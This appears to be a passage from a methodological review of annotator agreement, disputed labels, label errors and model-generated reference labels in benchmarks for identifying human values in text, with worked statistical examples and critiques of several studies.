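Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. It runs from "slight" (up to 0.20) through "fair" (0.21 to 0.40), "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) and "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80) to "almost perfect". Landis and Koch based the boundaries on their own opinion and offered no evidence for them. Chetvergov and colleagues call both *STONIC* kappas moderate, although 0.403 rounds to 0.40, the top of "fair", but the difference between 0.40 and 0.41 is unimportant. The words also don't apply to AC1, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out, because the two measures have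 different chance terms.

The usual minimum for alpha, 0.667, is stricter, and social scientists customarily draw only tentative conclusions from values below 0.800. A single threshold cannot suit every task, because equally careful annotators get different results on different label schemes. Suppose that two annotators each choose the right label 85% of the time and otherwise pick a wrong one at random. With two equally common labels, their kappa is 0.49, which is below the 0.667 minimum, but with ten it is 0.69, which is above it.

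Cut-offs also treat agreement between individuals as a measure of the final label's reliability, which is usually higher when the label is decided by majority. If the *STONIC* annotators made independent mistakes, the majority labels of two such panels would agree with a kappa of about 0.7, though shared misreadings probably make the true figure lower. James describes proposals to replace fixed cut-offs with replication, in which a second group labels the same items. Builders could do this for a few hundred items to see how much their reference labels depend on who annotated the texts.

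### Confidence intervals and results for each value

An agreement figure from a sample of texts is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. In the two examples with 100 texts, the interval for kappa runs from about 0.56 to 0.84 for security and from about 0.06 to 0.58 for tradition. The range for tradition covers almost no agreement to fairly good agreement. The Russian benchmark, with its 1,000 texts, has a much narrower interval, roughly 0.55 to 0.62.

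Researchers often calculate such intervals with a bootstrap. A program draws texts at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the dataset contains. It calculates kappa for this new collection, then repeats both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Menzner and Leidner stress that the draws must match the design of the study. For *STONIC*, the program should draw whole answers rather than single pairs of an answer and a value, because an annotator who misreads an answer may mislabel several of its values at once. Treating the 2,000 pairs as independent could make the interval up to three times too narrow.

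An overall figure can also hide large differences in agreement between values. Menzner and Leidner show that, for yes/no labels, the overall Fleiss's kappa is an average of the kappas for the individual labels, weighted by 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the label's frequency. Rare labels therefore count for little. At their frequencies in ValuesML, societal security (8.6%) would count about 39 times as much as humility (0.2%), so annotators could disagree on almost every case of humility without visibly changing the overall kappa.

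In Menzner and Leidner's example with 31 types of bias, the overall kappa is 0.23, but kappa is 1.00 for faulty analogies and −0.13 for political bias. The example has only four sentences, so it is weak evidence about those annotators, but agreement in a value benchmark could vary between categories in the same way. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* likewise recommends calculating kappa for every category.

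In the Russian benchmark, at least one person chose the reference label for 95.0% of texts (interval 93.5% to 96.2%). The share ranged from 88% to 99% across individual values. With 100 texts per value, the intervals for the lowest and highest shares are about 80% to 93% and 95% to nearly 100%, so the difference between them is probably not just chance. This measure is lenient, though, because if two people chose at random, at least one would pick the reference label 19% of the time.

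For each value, a benchmark should therefore report the number of items, the share of "present" labels, raw agreement, and kappa with an interval. It is also worth reporting how often a second annotator finds the value when the first one does, because most readers will find this figure easier to interpret than kappa. In the examples above, it is 84% for security and 40% for tradition.

### Agreement and correctness

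Annotators can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose a guide tells them to label every mention of money as power. They would all give that label to "She spent her savings on her brother's operation", and kappa would be high, but the sentence expresses benevolence. James makes the general point that agreement shows only how consistently people apply a scheme, and that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. Low agreement is equally hard to interpret without reading the texts, because some may have several defensible labels. Agreement among people also does not show whether an automatic judge could replace one of them, which needs a separate test.

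Builders can look for shared mistakes by comparing the annotators' labels with labels from another source. In the Russian benchmark, people matched the reference label 78.1% of the time (kappa 0.756), more often than they matched each other. Both people in a pair chose the same value for 624 texts, but that value matched the reference label for only 611. On the other 13, two people working independently agreed on a value that the two models had not chosen. These 13 texts count as agreement in kappa, but if each text has only one most prominent value, either the people or the reference label must be wrong. Someone has to reread the 13 texts with the definitions at hand to find out which.

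## Disagreement that is not error

When two annotators give a text different labels, one of them may have misread it, or the text may support both labels. A benchmark that treats every disagreement as a mistake will penalize judges for answers that many people consider reasonable.

### Two views of a disputed label

Benchmark builders who use a majority vote usually assume that a text has one meaning, which competent readers share. On this view, each label is an imperfect reading of that meaning, and the majority label is the best estimate because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. There is a good case for this assumption, since writers rely on readers to take their words in roughly the same way, and a value system has definitions so that people can settle which value a text belongs under.

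On the opposing view, readers can legitimately find different values in the same text. Homayounirad and colleagues take this view of the argument for a multi-party system, which one annotator labelled with universalism and another with achievement and personal security. The argument is that such a system would bring fresh ideas. It includes no reason why they matter, so each annotator had to supply one, and the text is compatible with both. A third reader might choose self-direction, since new ideas come from independent thought. If three annotators made these choices, each value would get one vote out of three, and the majority label would contain no values even though every annotator found at least one.

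Homayounirad and colleagues also appeal to value pluralism, the view that moral frameworks can differ without any being mistaken. This argument is less convincing because people who rank values differently can still agree on which value a text appeals to, just as an atheist can recognize an appeal to religious tradition. Pluralism may explain why people disagree about multi-party systems, but it does not adequately explain why they label a text about them differently.

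### Forced choice and response sets

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which an annotator could consider several labels correct, a condition called rating indeterminacy. Most benchmarks use forced choice, so annotators must pick one label even for these items. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every label the annotator considers reasonable. If the question is whether a text expresses universalism, the response set can be "yes", "no" or both.

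An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates three influences on a forced-choice label. Interpretation is the response set that an annotator would give consistently when working carefully. Error changes this set if the annotator overlooks a reasonable label or accepts an unreasonable one. Forced selection then reduces the set to a single label. For one item,

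*O* = *F*(*Eθ*),

where *θ* lists the share of annotators with each careful response set. *E* contains the probabilities that error turns one set into another, and *F* the probabilities of picking each label from each set. *O* lists the shares of the labels that the builder finally sees.

Suppose 100 people decide whether the multi-party argument expresses universalism. On a careful reading, 20 would accept only "yes", 10 only "no" and 70 either answer. Seven of the 70 overlook the case for "yes". The other 63 have to choose, and two thirds of them choose "no" because they say "yes" only when they are sure.

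| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful interpretation | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| After error | 20 | 17 | 63 |
| After forced selection | 41 | 59 | – |

The majority label is "no", although 90 of the 100 people would accept "yes" on a careful reading and only 80 would accept "no". Error explains little of this, since "no" would still have won by about 57 to 43 without it.

A group in which 41 people accept only "yes" and 59 accept only "no" would produce the same votes. That group is divided, whereas most people in the table accept both answers. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels alone cannot distinguish such groups. Infinitely many combinations of response sets fit the same votes unless every possible response set has its own option.

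The difference can reverse the ranking of two judges. Suppose one judge accepts both answers but says "yes" if it has to choose, while another accepts only "no". Measured against the majority label, the first judge is wrong and the second is right. Measured against the response sets that people actually gave, in which 83% accepted "yes" and 80% accepted "no", the squared errors are

(1 − 0.83)² + (1 − 0.80)² = 0.07 for the judge that accepts both, and

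(0 − 0.83)² + (1 − 0.80)² = 0.73 for the judge that accepts only "no".

Builders can avoid much of the problem by adding a clearly defined "maybe", which Guerdan and colleagues recommend requiring whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. A value benchmark could call this option "arguably present". Builders can also tell annotators how to choose in ambiguous cases, as the ValuesML guide did by asking for the one dominant value. Such a rule makes the labels more consistent but hides which texts were ambiguous, and a judge must be given the same rule to have a fair chance of matching the labels.

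### How much worse the chosen judge can be

Researchers often choose the judge that agrees best with human labels. Guerdan and colleagues tested this practice with nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. The judges they selected with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those they selected with response sets. They measured performance on deciding which outputs to block and on estimating how many outputs have a certain property, which a value profile also requires.

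The 31% loss is the largest the researchers found, and it depends partly on simulation. The existing datasets contained only forced-choice labels, so the researchers had to model the human response sets. They repeated the analysis for a range of assumed probabilities that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They could estimate this probability for the models by asking for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. For the fluency of summaries, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models. Two models can therefore interpret a summary in the same way and still give different forced-choice labels.

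In one comparison on the fluency task, a forced-choice measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The models are old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but any judge that resolves ambiguous items differently from people could cause the same problem.

The 11 tasks covered properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, but none involved naming values, so the loss on a value benchmark could be smaller or larger than 31%. Builders can measure this loss with moderate effort. In the experiments, 100 pairs of forced-choice and response-set ratings were enough to select judges almost as well as complete response sets did.

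### Six experts and twelve interviews

Long texts leave annotators even more room to disagree. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) used 12 interviews of about two hours each, in which people in China discussed their hopes, worries and families. Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, independently chose the most prominent values in each interview from a list of 58 specific values, which the researchers then grouped into Schwartz's ten. A majority vote produced the three reference values for each interview. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389, well below the usual minimum of 0.667.

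To put the models' scores in context, Kostina and colleagues compared each expert's choices with the combined choices of the other five. They call the average result the human ceiling. The table gives F1, which ignores the order of the three values, and rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list. Both range from 0 to 100.

| | F1 | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Human ceiling | 58.2 | 52.0 |
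| Qwen3 | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 24.9 | 17.9 |

Choosing three of ten values at random would give an F1 of 30, so the experts agreed much more than chance would produce but far from perfectly. Qwen3 was about as good as a typical expert at finding the three values and clearly worse at ordering them. The difference of 1.6 points in F1 is too small to be meaningful with 12 interviews. The name "ceiling" is misleading, because a judge that always named the majority's three values would score 100.

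Having to pick just three values could by itself explain the experts' low agreement, even if they all understood the interviews the same way. Suppose all six considered the same five values equally prominent, and each picked three of the five at random. An expert's picks would then share 1.8 values on average with the three that the others settled on, for an F1 of 60, close to the actual 58.2. Kostina and colleagues can't tell from their data whether this happened, but they could have checked if the experts had also listed every value they considered prominent.

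How much a model's answers vary across prompts does not reliably show which values experts dispute. Kostina and colleagues measured how much each model's use of each value changed with the prompt and compared this with how much the experts differed on the same value. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen3 and between 0.31 and 0.38 for the other models. Llama also varied much less across prompts than the experts varied among themselves, so its consistency would give a false impression of certainty.

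All four models named security far more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that this could be a bias or could reveal something the experts missed. Asking the experts whether security is a reasonable label for those interviews would help decide which.

### Alternatives to the majority label

A label distribution records the share of annotators who chose each label. To score a judge against it, researchers can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

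*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the share of people who chose a label, *q* is the probability the judge gives it, and the sum runs over all labels. The result is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the judge gives less probability to labels that many people chose. In the universalism example, with 41% "yes" and 59% "no", a judge that gives each label 50% gets a divergence of 0.02. A judge that is 99% sure of "no" gets 1.22, even though it matches the majority. Guerdan and colleagues found this to be one of the best measures when only forced-choice labels are available. Swapping *p* and *q* made it worse at selecting judges.

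The main drawback of label distributions is that they require many annotators. If three out of five people find a value in a text, the 95% interval for the share of the wider population who would find it runs from about 23% to 88%. With 30 out of 50, it still runs from 46% to 72%. A distribution also includes careless labels and the effects of forced selection.

Group-specific labels record the answers of each group of annotators separately. *Labels have Human Values*, by Parappan and Henao (2026), describes three ways to form the groups. A program can cluster the reasons annotators give for their labels, which requires a written reason for every label. Experts can assign annotations to values from an established list, such as Schwartz's ten. Researchers can also group annotators by age, ethnicity or location, but this requires personal data and only roughly indicates what people value.

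Parappan and Henao apply these methods to tasks such as judging whether a chatbot's answer is toxic. In a value benchmark, grouping annotations by Schwartz's values would be circular, because the labels are already values. An annotator who labels a text with universalism would be put in the universalism group just because of that label. Grouping by written reasons is also circular, but less so. Grouping annotators by their answers to a separate value questionnaire avoids this problem.

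A judge of group-specific labels should be calibrated within each group, so that when it gives a label a probability of 70% for a group, about 70% of that group's annotators choose the label. Suppose that 90% of one group and 50% of another, equally large group find the value "security" in a set of texts. A judge that always gives 70% is right on average but wrong by 20 points for both groups. Parappan and Henao trained a model to reduce such errors and report better calibration and prediction than with earlier methods. But the method needs enough annotators from every group, and even five people from each of four groups means 20 labels per text.

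Response sets, in which annotators mark every label they accept, need fewer people to show that a text is ambiguous, since a single annotator can accept two labels. Coverage is a simple score that passes a judge's answer if enough annotators accept it. It is lenient, because any answer passes when enough annotators accept both "yes" and "no". Squared error distinguishes better between judges, but the judge must also give response sets or probabilities.

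| Reference | Typical score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | F1 or share of matches | loses minority readings |
| Label distribution | Kullback–Leibler divergence | many annotators per text |
| Group-specific labels | calibration within each group | annotators from every group, and information about them |
| Response sets | coverage or squared error | more thought per text, and usually new labelling |

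Researchers can calculate label distributions and group-specific labels later only if a benchmark's builders publish each annotator's labels. Homayounirad and colleagues knew of only one value dataset, the argument dataset, that had several people's labels for each text.

### Predicting which texts people will dispute

Builders could save money by collecting extra labels only for texts that people are likely to dispute. Homayounirad and colleagues tested whether a program can find these texts in advance. They used the eight most frequent values in the argument dataset and the four annotators whose work overlapped most. They counted a text as disputed for a value if at least one annotator labeled it differently from the others.

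One method of predicting which texts annotators will dispute trained models to imitate each annotator and flagged a text if the imitations disagreed. Its F1 scores were between 0.25 and 0.36, below the 0.51 of random guessing. Another method trained a model directly on whether a text was disputed and scored between 0.65 and 0.80. Direct prediction has an advantage because a mistake in imitating any one annotator can create a false dispute or hide a real one.

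The gap between the methods may be partly artificial. Homayounirad and colleagues balanced the data for direct prediction by paraphrasing texts from the rarer class, which they could not do for the imitations. If the balanced data included the test items, direct prediction had an easier test, because F1 tends to be higher when half the items are positive.

They also suggest that people dispute achievement more than universalism because achievement depends more on personal goals. Their own agreement figures don't clearly support this, since Fleiss's kappa was only "fair" both for achievement and for universalism in the sense of concern for others. Predicting disputes helps in deciding where to send more annotators, but it doesn't explain why people disagree.

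### Telling interpretation from carelessness

Defenders of the majority label can reply that much disagreement comes from haste. In the argument dataset, annotators took an average of two minutes and 40 seconds to read each argument and answer 54 questions about it, which is less than three seconds per question. Even if four annotators interpreted every text identically, random errors in 5% of their answers would leave about 19% of the questions disputed under the rule that Homayounirad and colleagues used.

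Random slips cannot fully explain the disagreement, though, because they would occur equally often in all texts and a program could not predict them from the wording. Direct prediction works, which suggests that something in the texts causes part of the disagreement. The cause could be ambiguity, but it could also be difficult wording that leads people to make mistakes.

Builders can help distinguish careless slips from considered interpretations by having annotators relabel some of the same texts a few weeks later, without seeing their old labels. A slip will usually disappear, while an interpretation should mostly stay the same. Guerdan and colleagues similarly define interpretation in their model as what an annotator would consistently accept when working carefully. However, someone who has misunderstood a definition will repeat the mistake, so stability alone does not make a label reasonable.

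Misunderstandings are easier to find if annotators explain their labels. An annotator who chose universalism for the multi-party argument might write that more parties give more people a voice. Others can then check whether that reason fits the text and the definition, preferably without knowing how many annotators chose the label. If the annotator instead writes that universalism means having many ideas, the label rests on a misreading of the definition. People can invent a good reason for a careless label, but the text may still support that label.

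Annotators can also discuss their disagreements, which Homayounirad and colleagues mention as another remedy. If one annotator points out an overlooked phrase and the other changes the label at once, the disagreement probably came from an error. But people may also give in to a confident colleague, so benchmark builders should record labels and reasons both before and after the discussion.

These checks take too long to run on a whole benchmark, but a random sample of perhaps 200 disputed items would show which problem is more common. If most of the disagreements disappear, clearer instructions and a majority label should be enough. If most remain and the reasons fit the texts, builders should collect response sets for the disputed items, or publish the label distribution and score judges against it.

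## Wrong labels and labels written by models

A label error is a reference label that careful, informed annotators would reject. Such errors are common even in well-known benchmarks. *RankJudge* (2026) cites audits that found faults in about 6% of the questions in heavily used parts of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and an average error rate near 3% in the ten most cited image benchmarks. Values are harder to name than objects in photographs, so the rate in a value benchmark could well be higher. Label errors can raise or lower a judge's score, depending on whether the judge makes the same mistakes.

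### Random errors

Suppose that each item has two possible labels, "present" and "absent". A random share *e* of the reference labels is wrong, and the judge's true accuracy is *a*. The judge matches the reference label if both are right, which has probability *a*(1 − *e*). It also matches if both are wrong, because with only two labels two wrong answers must be the same. Therefore

score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

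| True accuracy | Score if 10% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 85% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% |

Random errors multiply the gap between any two judges by 1 − 2*e*, here 0.8, so the ten points between the second and third rows become eight. They don't change the expected order of the judges, but they make it harder to establish. Detecting a gap that is a fifth smaller takes about 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many items.

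If benchmark builders know *e*, they can reverse the formula:

*a* = (score − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

The correction then turns a score of 86% back into the true 95%. If only 5% of the labels were wrong, the same score would mean a true accuracy of 90%, so the correction depends on an accurate estimate of *e*. With ten values instead of two labels, a judge's wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the nine wrong values, the second term of the score becomes (1 − *a*)*e*/9, and gaps shrink by 11% instead of 20%.

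### Shared errors

The formula no longer holds if the judge tends to go wrong on the same items as the labels. Let *s* be the share of items on which both are wrong. With two possible labels, the judge and the reference differ only when exactly one of them is wrong, so

score = *a* − *e* + 2*s*.

The table applies this to 100 items with ten wrong labels and a judge that is right on 90.

| Wrong labels that the judge repeats | Score |
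|---|---|
| 1 of 10, as expected by chance | 82% |
| 5 of 10 | 90% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% |

The score exceeds the judge's true accuracy when the judge repeats more than half of the wrong labels. In the last row, a judge with 90% accuracy gets a perfect score, while a judge with 95% accuracy and independent mistakes gets 86%.

Labels written by a language model make this problem likely, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* models is worth is approximately

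*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two models. It was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these answers were wrong. Independent mistakes would have made that about 0.02%. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel.

Asking one model repeatedly does not reliably expose its errors either. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, varied financial questions and found that 60% of the model's wrong answers were consistent.

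Shared errors also affect comparisons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that using one model's answers as the answer key inflates the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same developer. For this reason, Kohli used the older RewardBench rather than RewardBench 2, in which some reference labels are based on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude.

### How the Russian benchmark got its labels

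Chetvergov and colleagues began with Russian texts from existing collections, including messages on sensitive topics and examples from an ethics test. ValueLlama labelled the candidates, and GPT-4.1-mini then labelled more than half of them, choosing one of the ten values or "none". The researchers kept only the texts for which both models chose the same value. For each value, they then took the 100 texts with the highest scores, with at most 60 from any one source.

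| Stage | Texts |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 70,649 |
| Labelled by both models | 43,165 |
| Same value from both models | 14,516 |
| Final benchmark | 1,000 |

This procedure takes little effort and removes many careless labels, but it keeps more of the easy texts than of the hard ones. Suppose that half the candidates are easy and half are hard. Each model labels 90% of the easy texts and 50% of the hard ones correctly, and the models' mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong values. The models then agree on 81% of the easy texts and 28% of the hard ones, so about three quarters of the remaining texts are easy. The remaining labels are 97% correct, but a third judge of the same ability would be right on 80% of the remaining texts, compared with 70% of all candidates.

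If the models share mistakes, more wrong labels remain. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question about an image wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. If that rate were 70% in the example, only about 85% of the remaining labels would be right.

Chetvergov and colleagues acknowledge that their filter emphasizes clear examples. It was also stricter for some values than for others. The 100 security texts came from 4,136 on which the models agreed, while the 100 benevolence texts came from only 425. The security texts may therefore be clearer examples of their value, although judges recognized benevolence most often.

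Filtering by agreement does not always make a benchmark much easier. *PADMÉ* (2026) generated test pairs for judges of AI agents and filtered them in several stages. The labels matched the human majority more often after each stage, while annotators' confidence rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2. But confidence is an indirect measure of difficulty, since people can be confident and wrong.

Choosing texts that models get wrong picks up mislabeled texts along with hard ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that a human check of ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that are difficult for models, found 41% of the sampled labels to be wrong.

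### What the human check shows

In the independent human check of the Russian benchmark, 611 reference labels matched both annotators' choices, 339 matched one and 50 matched neither. These counts give three different measures of support:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person chose the reference label | (611 + 339) / 1,000 | 95.0% |
| Share of all human labels that match it | (2 × 611 + 339) / 2,000 | 78.1% |
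| Both people chose it | 611 / 1,000 | 61.1% |

The 95.0% figure is lenient, because it counts a text as supported even when one of the two people rejected its label. The 61.1% figure is strict, because a single mistake by either person excludes a text. The 78.1% figure is the best guide to how often a typical annotator would agree with the reference, but none of the three is the share of correct labels.

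The three figures also add little to the 78.1%. If each person had a 78% chance of choosing the reference label on every text, independently of the other, both would choose it for 61% of texts and at least one would for 95%. The figures are some evidence against many labels being plainly wrong. If 100 were, both people should have rejected nearly all of them, but there were only 50 labels that both rejected.

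Another clue is that the 20 judges in the main analysis matched the reference label more often on texts with two supporters. Their agreement with the label averaged 68.3% on all texts, 69.1% on the 950 with at least one supporter and 70.6% on the 611 with two.

| People who chose the reference label | Texts | Judges' average match with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 611 | 71% |
| One | 339 | 66% |
| None | 50 | about 53% |

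The judges therefore chose the reference label for about half of the 50 texts on which both people had rejected it. If all 50 labels were wrong and the judges' mistakes were unrelated to those of the two labelling models, matches would be rare. So either many of the labels are right and both people were mistaken, or the judges share the labelling models' misreadings. A new panel of trained annotators could settle this by labelling the 50 texts, mixed with others so that they don't stand out.

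The disputed labels hardly affect the ranking of the judges, which has a rank correlation of 0.994 with the ranking on the 611 texts with full support. But the benchmark can't fairly rank ValueLlama or GPT-4.1-mini, because either model would score 100% by repeating its original labels, while people match only 78.1%.

### Checking a label and choosing one

People can check labels they are shown instead of labelling texts independently. This usually produces higher agreement, because an annotator may accept a label they would not have chosen.

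Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, used GPT-4o to label posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. GPT-4o labelled the post as security, for the writer's financial stability. An annotator who had not seen this label might well have chosen benevolence, since the post is also about helping a friend, but could still accept security as reasonable when shown it.

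Two people rated 290 of these labels from 1 to 5 for how reasonable they were. A 3 means that the value could apply but another may be more central, and a 4 means that it is relevant and well supported. The average was 4.10, and the two gave the same rating 58.3% of the time. A second rating concerned which verdict on the writer would show stronger commitment to the value. It averaged 4.38, with 71.7% exact agreement.

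Nie and colleagues conclude only that the labels are generally reasonable, and these results support that. The results don't show how often people would choose the same value, or how many labels are bad. An average of 4.10 could mean that nearly every label got a 4, or that 15% got a 1 and the rest averaged about 4.6. Publishing the number of labels at each rating would distinguish these cases.

Parappan and Henao also had psychologists verify labels, in this case Schwartz values that GPT-4o-mini had assigned to 3,000 samples. The psychologists agreed with 95% of the labels, compared with 78.1% for independent labels in the Russian benchmark. The texts, models and annotators also differed, so the method of checking is only one possible reason for the gap.

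*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) isolates the effect of seeing a model's label. Crowdworkers assigned themes to 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccination. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
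| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the higher F1 score comes entirely from the change in the human labels. GPT-4 is an old model, but plausible suggestions from a newer model could influence annotators just as much. The suggestions also made annotators agree with each other more often, so a high kappa doesn't show that labels are free of this influence. The suggestions didn't save time. Experts may be harder to sway than crowdworkers, but the experiment did not test this.

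The effect isn't always so large. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators reviewed a model's labels for sentiment and emotion, then later labelled texts themselves. Without the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. That check began with 40 text fragments, so it is much weaker evidence than Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

Builders can combine the two methods by having people label the texts independently and then check the labels. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label. They then judged whether each explanation supported its label, without being told who had written it. A second round like this exposes mistakes and is also fairer to a model's label, because people judge it alongside human alternatives.

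### Suspicious results in ValEval

Strange scores can point to problems with the labels. The table shows the share of ValEval's reference labels that people and four automatic judges matched. In ChatEval, several prompted models discuss each item. Kaleido-xl is a model trained on ValuePrism.

| | Schwartz: original | Schwartz: perturbed | Schwartz: generalization | Moral: original | Moral: perturbed | Moral: generalization |
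|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 60.2% | 68.7% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 82.7% | 49.3% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.0% | 70.6% | 83.3% | 67.6% | 50.9% | 32.2% |
| Basic prompt | 53.8% | 68.1% | 71.6% | 39.0% | 54.2% | 25.3% |
| ChatEval | 16.5% | 81.4% | 82.4% | – | – | – |
| Kaleido-xl | 35.4% | 50.6% | 60.4% | 22.7% | 26.7% | 64.8% |

On the original Schwartz items, the crowdworkers did far worse than the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and fairly weak model, even though they had the same guidelines as Yao and colleagues' graduate annotators. This may be because the graduates followed conventions that the guidelines don't mention. A model can learn such conventions from the training labels, which the crowdworkers never saw. The crowdworkers may also have been less careful, or some labels may be consistently wrong in a way that the model learned to repeat. These explanations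 are inferences from the scores.

ChatEval's results are harder to explain by the difficulty of the texts. Its accuracy was 16.46% on the original Schwartz items and 81.42% on the perturbed versions, while random guessing among three labels would give about 33%. ChatEval and two other methods also scored exactly 82.35% on the generalization set, but no whole number of correct answers out of 406 items gives that percentage. The researchers may have run these methods on a smaller sample, or the software may have misread some answers, but both are guesses.

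On the moral generalization set, most judges scored between 24% and 35%, and many were clearly below chance. They probably disagreed with the labels in some systematic way, because difficulty alone would not push scores below chance. Kaleido-xl scored by far the highest, at 64.75%, though it did worst on the other two moral sets.

Yao and colleagues may often have matched norms from Moral Stories, the source of these items, to foundations they fit poorly, which could have led the annotators to label about 65% of the items "unrelated to". A judge that never gave that answer would then be wrong on most items, while one that nearly always gave it would score about 65%. That would explain Kaleido-xl's reversal if "unrelated to" is much rarer in the other two sets. Alternatively, some "adhere to" and "oppose to" labels may have been swapped when the data was converted. Counting how often each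 published label occurs with each answer from a judge would test both explanations. Until someone does this, the column is a poor basis for ranking judges.

### Estimating the true labels

Like MACE, the program used for the argument dataset, a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels alone. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes its two ingredients: the frequency of each true label and a confusion matrix for each judge or annotator. The matrix gives the probability of each answer for each true label. The probability that the true label is *c* is then proportional to

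*π*(*c*) × *C*₁(*c*, *y*₁) × *C*₂(*c*, *y*₂) × …,

where *π*(*c*) is the frequency of *c*, *y*₁ is the first annotator's answer, and *C*₁(*c*, *y*₁) is the probability that this annotator gives that answer when *c* is true.

Since nobody knows the true labels, a program usually starts from the majority votes. It uses them to estimate the frequencies and confusion matrices, uses those to recalculate the probable true labels, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

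Suppose that a value is present in half of the texts. One annotator is right 90% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. The reliable annotator says "present" and the other two say "absent". The two products are

present: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and

absent: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018.

The value is therefore present with probability 0.072 / 0.090 = 80%, even though the majority label is "absent". If the value occurred in only 20% of texts, the probability would be 50%.

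Multiplying the probabilities assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, given the true label. Two models that share mistakes violate this assumption. Because their labels often agree, the method can overestimate their reliability and underestimate that of an independent person. On one of Kohli's datasets, the method matched the human majority on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple vote.

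The method also needs many labels. With ten values, each confusion matrix has 90 probabilities to estimate. The 12 annotators of the Russian benchmark gave about 167 labels each, fewer than two per probability. The method also assumes that each item belongs to one of a fixed set of classes. *AGORA* (2026) shows that this assumption is wrong when the underlying quality is continuous, as the strength of a value may be. The method cannot represent a text that supports two values equally well either.

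### Audits and corrections

In a relabelling audit, people recheck existing reference labels. Checking every item takes a lot of work, so auditors often use models to find labels that may be wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, all usable model answers agreed with each other and contradicted the reference label on 134 of 1,500 questions. The paper calls these only candidates for correction, because models often make the same mistakes.

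*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model that jointly estimates the ability of the tested systems and the difficulty of the items. Such a model can reveal, for example, items that strong systems fail more often than weak ones. Of the items the audit flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The audit also found a reward model that matched 78% of the labels identified as wrong, while its peers matched 38%. Such a high match rate is a sign that a system may have seen the benchmark's answers.

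Auditors should also check a random sample of unflagged items. If a method with the error rates just given flags 100 of 1,000 items, 81 of the flagged items and 27 of the other 900 would have problems, so an audit of flagged items alone would miss a quarter of the problems. Model judges in *Hard or Mislabeled?* missed a larger share, about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

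Auditing only the labels that differ from the models' answers can also bias the scores. Those models gain a point each time auditors replace a label with the models' answer, while wrong labels that match the models' answers stay uncorrected. Auditors who know which label came from a model may also favour or distrust it. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) avoids this by showing experts the original label and the model's label in random order, without saying which is which. A value benchmark should also let the experts accept both or neither.

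*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that relabelling can introduce new errors, so builders should never overwrite an old label without recording it. They can publish a numbered version of the benchmark with a list of changes that gives the old label, the new label, the reason and the number of people who agreed. The list also helps people who have reused the data catch errors that would otherwise pass unnoticed into later benchmarks.

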